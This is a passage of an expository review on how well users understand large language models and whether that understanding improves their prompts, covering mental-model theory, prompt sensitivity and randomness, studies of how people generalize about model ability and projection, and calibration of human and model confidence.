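# How well users understand large language models, and whether understanding improves their prompts

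## What a mental model of a language model is and how it reaches the prompt

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Its developers train a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, on a very large body of writing. *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making* (Eigner and Händler, 2024) lists summarising, translating and answering questions among the things such a program can do. ChatGPT is the best-known example. A prompt is the text a user gives the model to get a result, and it can be a question, a one-line command or two pages of instructions. Prompting is harder than it looks. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that users consistently struggle with it, leaving out detail and getting answers they do not want.

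What people write in a prompt depends partly on what they believe about the language model, including what it can do, how it will interpret their words, and how much detail it needs. Psychologists and designers call such a set of beliefs a mental model. Researchers want to know how accurate users' mental models are and whether people with more accurate ones write better prompts. These questions need separate answers because a person can learn something true about a language model and still write the same prompts as before.

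### Mental models

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality to anticipate events, according to *What are mental models?*, an introduction on a website about the theory. Philip Johnson-Laird developed the proposal into a general account of reasoning in his 1983 book *Mental Models*. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) summarizes his definition of a mental model as an internal representation of an external reality that people construct to understand and reason about the world. A mental model keeps the structure of what it represents but drops most of the detail, much as a stick figure has arms and legs but no fingers.

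A second book with the same title came out that year. Anderson, Howe and Tolmie describe Johnson-Laird's treatment as general and the other book as a collection of studies of specific cases. One of its chapters is about machines. Norman argued in *Some Observations on Mental Models* that the purpose of a mental model is prediction, so people should be able to "run" it in their heads to see what the device would do. A mental model of a language model, then, is a person's internal picture of the system, used to predict what it will do. Norman also distinguished the user's mental model from the researcher's reconstruction of it, which he called "a model of a model". Nobody can observe a belief directly, so every study has to infer users' understanding from what they say, predict or do.

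Norman's evidence came from watching experienced users of pocket calculators think aloud. They pressed the clear key several times before each problem, even on machines that did not need clearing, and explained that a press sometimes fails to register. One user of another type of calculator always hit the enter key twice and called that habit "just a superstition". Norman thought the repeated clearing was sensible because an extra keypress takes almost no effort, works on every calculator, and spares people from remembering how each machine works. The users' mental models were incomplete, unstable and mixed up with memories of similar devices, but they could still do their calculations.

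Researchers distinguish between functional and structural mental models. A functional model is knowledge of what a system does and how to use it. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a novice who believes that a computer remembers typed text once the user presses "save". That belief is enough to predict that switching the machine off without saving will lose the work. A structural model adds knowledge of how the system works inside, such as where the text is kept before and after saving. Someone with a functional model of a chatbot might know that naming the audience in the prompt improves a speech, while someone with a structural model would also know something about how the chatbot generates each word.

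Teaching notes in UC Irvine's *Mental models* recommend functional models for everyday use and structural ones for breakdowns, and add that people rarely gain structural knowledge from use alone. It isn't clear that the same advice applies to language models. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of mental model in a study using a writing assistant.

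### From beliefs to a prompt and back

Norman describes users as running a mental model in their heads, which suggests a sequence for prompting. The user sees some of a language model's answers and forms beliefs about what it can do. Given a new task, the user predicts what each prompt they think of would yield, picks one and sends it. They then keep or revise their beliefs based on the result. Any one of these steps can fail even when the others succeed. Researchers often test the prediction step alone by measuring simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's answers.

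Users can bring beliefs from their experience with other software. Hoefer's *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development* describes a study in which 18 people tried a calendar that used a language model to turn a spoken account of the day into entries. The system generally handled long, disordered accounts well, but some participants still dictated clipped statements in strict order. One was used to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, cutting in after a pause. Another had used Zoom's automatic transcripts and assumed they had to "speak like a computer". The computer science students spoke most cautiously, while people with less technical experience talked to the calendar more as they would to a friend. Hoefer inferred these beliefs from remarks people made while working, so the study shows how an old belief could shape a command, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

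The choice of prompt can also depend on effort. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, expect users to weigh the work of improving a prompt against the gain they foresee in the output. A user who knows that a longer prompt would work better may still send a shorter one because an adequate answer is enough. Norman's clear-key example shows a similar trade-off, in which people take easy actions to avoid harder thinking.

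There is some evidence that users' beliefs about language models have changed. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 1,000 prompts sent to ChatGPT in 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The largest change, 14.9 percentage points, was away from spelling out the requested action and towards leaving the system to infer it. They suggest that users have come to expect the system to infer more from a short prompt. That is plausible, but comparing two samples cannot distinguish users who changed their minds from new users with different habits.

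People also hold on to wrong beliefs. Kulesza and colleagues cite earlier work by Tullio and colleagues on a program that predicted whether office workers were available. Users who met contradictory evidence often interpreted it to fit what they already believed. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) similarly argues that language models' fluent conversation encourages users to treat them as human and to forgive failures that should make them reconsider their beliefs about the models.

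### Three gulfs between a goal and a result

Designers use two terms from Norman's *Cognitive Engineering* (1986) for the places where this sequence breaks down. The gulf of execution is the distance between a person's goal and the actions the machine allows. The gulf of evaluation is the distance between what the machine displays and a judgement about whether the goal is any closer. Norman's refrigerator had both. It had one dial for the freezer and one for fresh food, but each seemed to affect both compartments, so he could not tell which to turn. The temperature then took 24 hours to settle, by which time he might have forgotten what he had changed.

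Norman saw only two ways to bridge the gulf between a user and a system: a designer can make the system fit the user better, or the user can adapt to the system through training and experience.

In Norman's full account, a person sets a goal, forms an intention, specifies the actions and executes them, then perceives, interprets and evaluates what happened. Subramonyam and colleagues observe that design researchers mostly took the intention for granted. Someone who clicks the "Bold" button has already decided to make the text bold. With a language model, specifying actions takes much less work because the user only has to type a request, but the user still has to work out what to request. They call this difficulty the gulf of envisioning, which is the distance between a person's initial intention and a prompt written with foresight about how the model could produce a good output.

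Their everyday example is the prompt "Write a toast for Taylor". The gulf has three parts, and the toast runs into each.

The capability gap arises when a user doesn't know what the task should be, in terms the model could carry out. The user wants a toast but hasn't decided what belongs in it, how long it should run or how it should end. Someone writing the toast themselves would settle these things along the way, but someone who hands over the writing has to settle them in advance or leave them to the model.

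The instruction gap is not knowing how to put the intention into words. Suppose the user has decided on a warm speech with a joke in it. They could reasonably ask the model to "make it funny", "make it heartfelt" or "act as a best friend", and these prompts may produce quite different speeches.

The intentionality gap is not knowing what to expect of the output. A user who never thought about what a good toast for Taylor would contain has nothing to compare a draft with, and so can't tell whether the model could do better, or how. Subramonyam and colleagues distinguish this from Norman's gulf of evaluation, where the machine's feedback is unclear. Here the user can read the toast easily but lacks a clear intention to judge it against.

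To cross the gulf, the user could tell the model that Taylor is a best friend who is retiring, and ask for a speech of about five minutes with some humour and a good wish for the golf course. The user could also send the short prompt and correct the draft. But Subramonyam and colleagues, drawing on older research on problem solving, warn that people tend to fixate on the first version they see and polish it.

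The framework is a theory built from cognitive science and applied to three existing interfaces. *Texterial* (2026) divides the difficulties differently, placing uncertainty about what a language model can do under the gulf of execution and uncertainty about what to expect from it under the gulf of evaluation. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) points out that the envisioning account concerns the user's difficulty in forming an intention more than how a system acts on the intention it receives. The user's difficulty can also continue after the first prompt. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) reports that users of an AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps, still had trouble saying what they wanted changed once the work was under way.

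Only part of this gulf concerns beliefs about the language model. A user could know exactly how the model responds to every phrase and still have no idea what to say about Taylor, and understanding the model better would not help that user much.

### Why a language model is harder to picture than a calculator

Norman wrote in 1986 that it is fairly easy to give a specialised tool, such as a spreadsheet, a clear conceptual model, but that doing so for a general-purpose system is complex, "perhaps undoable". A language model is about as general as software gets. It also differs from a calculator in ways that make it harder for users to learn from experience.

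A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. It writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. In the usual procedure, described in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), the network computes a probability for each possible next token, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. At temperature zero, the program should always take the most likely token and produce the same answer each time, but in practice it may not. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that the small OpenAI model gpt-4o-mini, given the same prompts repeatedly at temperature zero, produced distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new text.

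One good answer is therefore weak evidence about a prompt, and users may not realise it. Ziems and colleagues cite research showing that the chat format of most products hides this randomness. But answers can differ in wording and still be equally good. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on one programming task and got a success rate close to 96% each time. So users are unlikely to predict the exact text of an answer, but they may be able to predict how often a prompt will succeed.

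A language model also accepts any wording and gives no error message when the wording is unhelpful. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews tests on 20 models and 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the instruction changed the models' scores and even their ranking. For one 2023 model, Llama-2-70B-chat, the scores from the best and worst prompts were 45 points apart. Newer models are less sensitive to examples and formatting tricks, but *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) concludes that the sensitivity has changed form rather than disappeared.

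Sensitivity to phrasing is a separate problem from randomness. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked models to pick the top 20 genes from the same data, using two prompts with similar meanings. For some models the two lists barely overlapped, even when each prompt gave nearly the same list every time. A user who only repeated one of the prompts would have been reassured, and would not have found out that the other phrasing gave a different answer.

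The program itself also changes. Providers sometimes update their models without announcing it and retire versions within 12 to 18 months, according to *AI Assurance* (2026). *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) sent the same programming prompts to several versions of Anthropic's Claude. One version wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python, and others returned empty data where an older version had filled in an answer. One prompt passed every test one day and failed one test the next, which the paper takes as a sign of an unannounced update. Ordinary randomness could also explain the change, and a user would find it just as hard to tell which was the cause.

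Providers sometimes announce such changes. *Prompt Migration* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning, in its GPT-4.1 guide, that existing prompts might not work immediately because the new model followed instructions more closely and inferred unstated rules less strongly. This advice was for people building software, and it ran against the trend Šekrst and Karlić found among ChatGPT users, who were leaving more unstated. Users' beliefs can also lag behind improvements. Hoefer cites research on voice assistants in which early users learned that the assistants were poor and did not test what else they could do once the assistants had improved.

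### When a more accurate belief changes the result

Suppose a user is choosing between two prompts for a task, and both take the same effort. The user expects prompt A to succeed 80% of the time and prompt B 60%, and so sends A. If the true rates are 50% for A and 70% for B, sending A lowers the chance of success by 20 percentage points. If the true rates are instead 60% for A and 40% for B, the user's estimates are still off by 20 points on average, but A is the better prompt, so the user loses nothing by sending it.

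The loss is the true success rate of the best prompt the user considers minus the true success rate of the prompt they send. This calculation doesn't include how wrong the user's beliefs are. Two more cases show how weak the link between accurate beliefs and good results can be.

| User expects (A, B) | True rates (A, B) | Average error | User sends | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 60% | 50%, 70% | 20 points | A | 20 points |
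| 80%, 60% | 60%, 40% | 20 points | A | none |
| 65%, 60% | 50%, 70% | 12.5 points | A | 20 points |
| 10%, 90% | 50%, 70% | 30 points | B | none |

More accurate beliefs improve a prompt only when they change which prompt the user chooses. In the third row, the user's expectation for A has fallen from 80% to 65%, which is much closer to the truth, and the user would score better on a test of understanding. The user still sends A, however, and gets the same result as in the first row. In the fourth row, the user's beliefs are the least accurate of all, but they rank the prompts correctly.

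The arithmetic leaves out any prompt the user never thinks of. If a third wording would succeed 90% of the time, knowing exactly how often A and B succeed will not help the user think of it, which is the gulf of envisioning again. The arithmetic also covers only the choice of prompt. The user in the second row loses nothing by sending A, but someone who expects 80% of the answers to be right and gets 60% may check too few of them.

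## How people infer what a model can do from the answers they see

Few people who expect a prompt to succeed 80% of the time have tried it often enough to know. They have usually guessed from the model's answers to other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind this guess the human generalization function. It takes a question and the model's answer to it, and returns a person's belief that the model will answer a different question correctly.

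### One answer as evidence about another

Suppose a person thinks a language model has a 60% chance of answering a question about tax law correctly. They then watch it get an arithmetic problem wrong and lower their estimate to 45%. Vafa and colleagues write the first belief as b(x), where x is the tax question, and the second as b(x | x′), where x′ is the arithmetic problem. The belief change is the second minus the first, here −15 percentage points. In the simplest version of the framework, the person gives the model every question for which their belief exceeds some threshold, and no others.

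Users give a model the questions they think it can handle, so two models can get different questions even when the same person uses both. A benchmark, by contrast, tests every model on the same standard set of questions.

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the consequence with two imaginary models. Both answer every arithmetic question correctly, but the first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. On a test with 100 questions of each kind, the first model would get 100 of the 300 right and the second would get 200, doing at least as well on every question.

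Suppose a user briefly tries both models to decide which tasks to give each one. The user correctly concludes that the first model can only do arithmetic. The second model's answers lead them to think it can do any mathematics.

| Model | Questions the user gives it | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (arithmetic only) | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Second (arithmetic and multivariable calculus) | 300 | 200 | 100 | 67% |

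The better model ends up with the worse record because the user trusted it with questions it could not answer. But this second model also gave the user 100 more correct answers, so whether the user is worse off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each right answer gains one point and each wrong answer loses c points, the first model scores 100 and the second scores 200 − 100c. The second is the worse choice only if a wrong answer loses more than a right one gains.

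Vafa and colleagues prove that, for almost any pair of models, the worse one can outperform the better one, depending on which questions users give each. For example, the better model would fail every time if a user gave it only a question it gets wrong, while the worse model would succeed every time if given only a question it gets right. The proof doesn't show that real users choose this badly, so the researchers needed data on how people generalize.

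Researchers surveyed people on Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then estimated again for the first question. Respondents never learned the model's name. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, on subjects from literature and law to logic puzzles, and the survey produced 18,972 judgements.

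In a pilot that paired questions at random, people usually kept their first estimate. To collect more examples of changed estimates, the researchers trained BERT, a small older language model, after each stage to predict which pairs would shift beliefs, and used more of those pairs in the next stage. For the final test, they took two-thirds of the pairs from the 1% that BERT ranked most likely to shift beliefs. Even then, a majority of respondents changed their estimate on only 43% of the test pairs.

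When people did change their beliefs, they did so in fairly predictable ways. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's estimates and one that had not, BERT ranked them correctly about 81% of the time. It also predicted that people would change their beliefs after 46% of wrong answers and 32% of right ones. For instance, if a model answered an easy question about colours correctly, people's confidence in it on a hard chemistry question would barely change, but a wrong answer would affect it. One respondent explained, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

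Vafa and colleagues then tested how well eight models fitted these expectations: Alpaca 7B, StripedHyena Nous 7B, Mistral Instruct 7B, Llama-2 in three sizes (7B, 13B and 70B), GPT-3.5 turbo and GPT-4. The B figures give each network's size in billions of adjustable numbers. The researchers used BERT to estimate what a person would believe after seeing one answer, and compared that belief with whether the model got the next question right. Their score rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. It weights right and wrong answers equally for a user who wants to be 50% sure before relying on a model, but counts a wrong answer 99 times as heavily for a user who wants to be 99% sure.

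With equal weights, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569 out of 1, and Alpaca lowest, at 0.466. At the 99% threshold, Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392, and GPT-4 lowest, at 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The evidence for that reversal is weaker than it sounds. GPT-4 still came first at a 90% threshold, and the gap at 99% is only 0.013. At 99%, the score comes almost entirely from questions the model got wrong and roughly equals the average doubt people would have about those answers. People would have given either model's wrong answers a little over a 60% chance of being right. The score also divides out the number of mistakes, so making fewer of them doesn't improve GPT-4's result. The figures support only the conclusion that people could foresee GPT-4's remaining mistakes no better than Alpaca's.

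The likely reason is that BERT used only the two questions and whether the first answer was right, so a stronger model would be trusted more only if it got more first questions right. Each correct first answer raised expectations for the second question, even when the model then got the second one wrong. In the survey, for example, Llama-2 70B calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed a basic arithmetic problem, and it kept track of players swapping positions in a soccer match but failed a nearly identical puzzle.

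The same way of generalizing predicts people's performance better than language models'. In a smaller experiment with chemistry and logic questions, respondents knew that the answers came from either humans or AI systems, but not which. Their confidence matched the humans' performance on a second question more closely than the language models'. Since respondents could not tell the sources apart, they presumably generalized the same way for both.

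### Judging a model as if it were a person

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, also found that people mispredict how well a language model performs, in their case on school mathematics. They attribute the mistakes to "human projection", the assumption that whatever is hard for a person is hard for an AI. They tested only one model, so their results don't show whether larger models mislead people more.

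Part of this reasoning is sensible. A pupil who fails an easy sum probably has less ability than one who fails a hard sum, and solving a hard problem is better evidence of ability than solving an easy one. Test designers score pupils on the same assumptions. The trouble starts when people use human difficulty to decide which of an AI's successes and failures are informative. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty a person perceives as a weighted average:

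perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × true AI difficulty

If λ is 0, the person judges each task by how hard it really is for the AI. If λ is 1, they judge it only by how hard it is for people.

Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school test to paid adults and to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT got 82% right and the adults 67%, but ChatGPT failed about as often on problems that nearly every adult could solve as on the hardest ones. Participants in the next experiment expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that more adults failed. For every 10-point rise in the share of adults who failed a problem, they expected ChatGPT's chance of success to fall by 3.2 points and another person's to fall by 6.5. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, and gained more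 when it solved a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux do not claim that ChatGPT's pattern of errors holds for AI in general, and newer models may have a different one.

Someone who sees ability as a single general trait will also tend to assume that an AI that beats humans at one kind of task beats them at every kind. In another experiment, participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either a human or an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. With ten problems of each kind, that produces 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 from always choosing the AI.

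When the AI had a name and its answers appeared on screen as if someone were typing them, 34% of participants still chose it for both kinds of problem after all 60 rounds. When it was presented as a neutral "black box", 15% did, and 73% chose the best policy, compared with 55% in the first group. Each group had fewer than 60 people and the two presentations differed in several ways, so it is hard to say how large the effect is or which feature caused it.

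Projection can also put people off a useful system. If a parent asks a chatbot which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat and advice on brands of baby food are both useless, but a person might plausibly make the first mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real errors by Dewey, a parenting chatbot. One group saw understandable errors, and the other saw stranger ones that parents had rated as equally useless. Afterwards, 49% of the first group chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of the second.

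Dreyfuss and Raux consider the second group's reaction a mistake because most of Dewey's answers are very useful. That is fair for Dewey, but a parent who has seen only a few errors can't know how useful the chatbot is overall, and a bizarre error from another chatbot might be a good reason to avoid it.

People project their own preferences onto a model, as well as their own sense of what is difficult. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) had 300 people make nine decisions involving tokens worth real money, such as how much to bet or give to a stranger. They then predicted what GPT-4o chose when it decided on behalf of a user, and earned a bonus for coming within 10%. Participants could read the exact instructions GPT-4o had received, which contained nothing about the user's tastes.

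He and colleagues measure projection onto AI with what they call relative prediction accuracy:

relative prediction accuracy = 1 − |P − Y| / (|P − Y| + |P − X|)

P is the participants' average prediction, Y is GPT-4o's average choice, and X is the participants' own average choice. The score is 1 if the average prediction matches GPT-4o's average choice and 0 if it matches the participants' own. Scores for the nine problems ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. Four of the problems show how the measure works.

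| Problem | People's own choice (X) | GPT-4o's choice (Y) | People's prediction (P) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give away part of 100 tokens, doubled for the recipient | 28.9 | 64.0 | 32.6 | 0.11 |
| Bet part of 200 tokens on a 50% chance of 2.5 times the stake | 91.8 | 123.1 | 96.8 | 0.16 |
| Guess two-thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100 | 50.7 | 24.1 | 48.6 | 0.08 |
| Bet part of 100 tokens on a 35% chance of triple the stake | 32.0 | 11.8 | 36.5 | 0.15 |

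In the first row, the prediction was 31.4 tokens away from GPT-4o's choice but only 3.7 from the human average, so the accuracy is 1 − 31.4/35.1, or about 0.11. The measure slightly overstates accuracy because it ignores direction. In the last row, people expected GPT-4o to bet more than they did, but it bet far less, and their accuracy is still 0.15.

Participants also projected their own tastes onto GPT-4o. A participant who gave away 10 more tokens than another typically predicted that GPT-4o would give away 3.5 to 5 more tokens than the other participant predicted. The same pattern appeared in a giving problem that participants had not faced themselves, so they were not simply repeating remembered answers. In a follow-up experiment, people projected their tastes onto other people about as strongly, but their average predictions were much closer to the truth.

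He and colleagues show with a mathematical model that, because of this kind of error, improving an AI can make users' decisions worse. Suppose a user's own quick guess is typically off by 10 points, and the user notices only half of an AI's bias. An AI that is off by 21 points seems to be off by 10.5, so the user relies on their own guess. An improved AI that is off by 19 seems to be off by 9.5, so the user relies on the AI instead, and the error grows from 10 points to 19.

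A similar mistake could affect prompts. Someone who assumes the model already shares their attitude to risk has little reason to mention it. Leaving it out would widen the steerability gap, which is the difference between the best output the model could give them and the output they get. This is a plausible guess, because participants in this experiment wrote no prompts.

### Expectations that survive experience

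He and colleagues found no evidence that experienced users predicted GPT-4o's choices better, so people may not lose these habits as they use AI more. But this finding compares different people instead of following the same people over time, and the experienced ones may have used AI for quite different things.

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 participants to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an AI system. Two-thirds of them then saw the true scores. The researchers had matched the AI systems to people with similar accuracy on each topic, so participants had no good reason to expect more of the AI.

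Participants who saw no scores expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8. Feedback shrank the difference, but after 16 sets participants still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate people.

Kelly and colleagues analysed the estimates with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing in which a score depends on a person's ability minus the difficulty of the questions. They applied it to perceived ability and perceived difficulty, and compared two versions, one with a single ability for all topics and one with a separate ability for each. The second fitted better, so participants recognised that an AI could be stronger in one topic than another. But they expected an AI's abilities to be much more strongly correlated across topics than a person's, although the real scores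 of the AI systems and the people were correlated to a similar degree.

Participants paired with a weak AI initially expected too little of it in mathematics and video games and too much of it overall. After the first round of feedback, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where their estimates were already too low. By the end, they still had not learned which topics the AI was good and bad at.

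These results seem to conflict with the survey by Vafa and colleagues, in which one answer rarely changed what people believed about another question. But a score out of 12 gives much more information than a single answer, and Kelly's participants followed the same AI system for a whole session. The trivia experiment is also in some tension with the finding that people project their personal tastes onto an AI, because participants' estimates of their own scores predicted what they expected of other people better than what they expected of an AI. Perhaps people assume that an AI knows far more than they do but have no similar reason to think its tastes differ from theirs.

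Using AI can even make a mistaken belief worse. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with 2,691 people on small tasks, such as adding two numbers or naming Olympic medallists. In one experiment, some people predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and others did the tasks.

| | Without AI | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
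| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People judged their own speed about right, so nearly all of the error came from their estimates for AI. Just writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average, longer than people had predicted for the entire task. On the easier versions of the tasks, using AI took 10 seconds longer than working without it.

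The third experiment assigned people to do two tasks either alone or with AI, then let them choose how to do the later ones. Those who started with AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who started alone. The group that started with AI was also less likely to agree that working alone would be faster, possibly because someone who uses AI for a task never finds out how long it would have taken without it. All the tasks took less than five minutes to do alone, so the experiments do not show that people overestimate how much time AI saves on long jobs.

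### Deciding whether a single answer is right

Besides forming general expectations of a model, users have to decide whether to believe a particular answer, often on a subject they know little about. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared two kinds of confidence in an answer. Model confidence is a probability calculated from the network's outputs, and chat products normally don't display it. Human confidence is a person's estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, after reading the question and the model's explanation. The 301 participants judged answers that GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 gave to exam questions, and answers that a small version of GPT-4o gave to trivia questions.

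Confidence is well calibrated if answers that get 80% confidence turn out right 80% of the time. To measure how far it falls short, the researchers sorted the answers into groups with similar confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

calibration error = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |confₘ − accₘ|

N is the total number of answers, nₘ is the number in group m, confₘ is the average confidence in that group and accₘ is the share that were right. Suppose a person is 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 36 (60%) are right, and 50% confident in 40 others, of which 20 (50%) are right. Confidence is off by 30 points in the first group and 0 in the second, so the error is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.18.

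A person can have a low calibration error without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right 60% of the time, someone who gives every answer 60% confidence has no calibration error. So Steyvers and colleagues also measured discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

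People's confidence in the answers was less accurate than the models' own on both measures. The difference in calibration error, called the calibration gap, appeared for all three models, and on the exam questions it arose mainly because people trusted the answers too much. On discrimination, the models scored between 0.75 and 0.78 and people about 0.59 to 0.60. Participants who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about an exam topic were not detectably better at judging the answers. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. On an ordinary mix of questions, people would probably overestimate the models less.

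Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A second experiment compared long explanations, short explanations, and bare answers with only a phrase such as "I am not sure". For GPT-3.5, the median long explanation was 115 words and the median short one was 34. Participants trusted the long explanations most and the bare answers least, but their discrimination scores were about the same with long explanations (0.54) as with bare answers (0.57).

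The wording also had a strong effect. People were less confident in an answer when its explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". To narrow the gap, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses in which unsure wording went with low model confidence and sure wording with high confidence. In that subset, both calibration and discrimination improved for all three models. This was a simulation, and no participant used a system whose wording reliably matched its confidence. People who did might learn to rely on the wording more, or might stop noticing it.

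Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved people's judgements of its answers but not the accuracy of their own, because people who could tell that an answer was doubtful still did not know the right one. The exam experiments did not let them look it up or ask again, as they could in everyday use. After seeing the model's answer, participants chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

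Users can also ask a model how sure it is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 models from 2024 and 2025, using question sets that included science, logic and reading comprehension. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard material, such as logic problems from a law school admission test, and underconfident on easy material, such as science questions.

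Michael and colleagues varied difficulty without changing the subject by having the models guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. The models also gave the chance that their guess would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers calculated the real chance from official life tables. On average, the models gave 80.5% for the 20-year range, where the real chance was 92.0%, and 34.2% for the 1-year range, where it was 9.6%.

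The reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, were much better calibrated than the ordinary chat models. The average calibration error was 0.037 for the five reasoning models and 0.150 for the six chat models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, stated 53.4% confidence on average when the real figure was 53.8%, while Claude Haiku 3, a chat model, stated 79.8% when it was 53.0%. A stated percentage can therefore be quite informative or nearly useless depending on the model, and a user who trusts it is likely to be most misled on the hardest questions. These results come from a single, unusual task, and the life tables may have been in some models' training data.

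## What users believe about how the systems work, and which beliefs predict them

Most Americans know what a chatbot does, but far fewer know how it produces its answers. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses a survey of 2,301 US adults that the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research conducted in August 2025. When asked what happens when a chatbot answers a question, 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database. Only 28% chose the most accurate option, that it guesses which words should come next based on patterns it has learned. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human writes each answer.

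Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing next-word guessing and 44% choosing the database. The survey did not follow anyone over time, so it cannot show whether regular use changes these beliefs. Some chatbots also search the web, which gives their users a reason to think that they look up answers.

Technical training helps only partly. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 final-year computer engineering students why language models hallucinate, or produce fluent but false text. Some described a search engine that makes something up when its database has no answer. Others described a program that picks likely words, or one that doesn't understand what it is saying. Fewer blamed vague or incomplete prompts.

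Shoufan and Esmaeil suggest that the search-engine view explains why students so often blamed gaps and errors in the training data. That inference is shaky, because a program that predicts words from patterns would also do worse on topics that were rare in its training data. But the students' answers do show a difference that matters in practice, since someone who blames the prompt will rewrite it, while someone who blames the data may see no point in doing so.

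Ganguly, Garika and Johri (2026), in *Uncovering Students' Mental Models of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, had 64 undergraduates draw concept maps (diagrams of linked ideas) about the use of generative AI. The researchers sorted the maps into five categories: technical process based, educational tool based, transition, consequence aware and integrated. The maps contained mostly declarative knowledge, such as the names of tools and their applications, with less procedural knowledge (how the technology works) and conditional knowledge (when and why to use it). According to Stanford's AI-drafted summary, 31 maps had declarative knowledge alone and 9 had all three kinds. The students were taking a course on technology ethics, which may have made them think more about consequences than other users would.

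People can also hold several mental models at once. The children in *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI* (2024) compared ChatGPT to Alexa or Google, but also expected it to be good at arithmetic because it was a computing technology. One was shocked when it got a maths question wrong. A survey that allows only one answer would miss this mixture. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) warns more generally that methods for eliciting mental models differ in what they assume a mental model is, so their results are hard to compare.

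### What programmers' prompts took for granted

Researchers can also look for beliefs in the prompts people write, such as requests for things a chatbot can't do. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) used WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users had free access to a chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and agreed to share their transcripts. This chatbot couldn't open web pages, run code, produce images or remember earlier conversations.

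The researchers started with 11,429 English conversations that contained Python code. Two language models screened them for signs of eight misconceptions, a third suggested labels, and a researcher checked every candidate. After the team removed duplicates and conversations in other languages, 754 remained, of which 450 showed at least one misconception.

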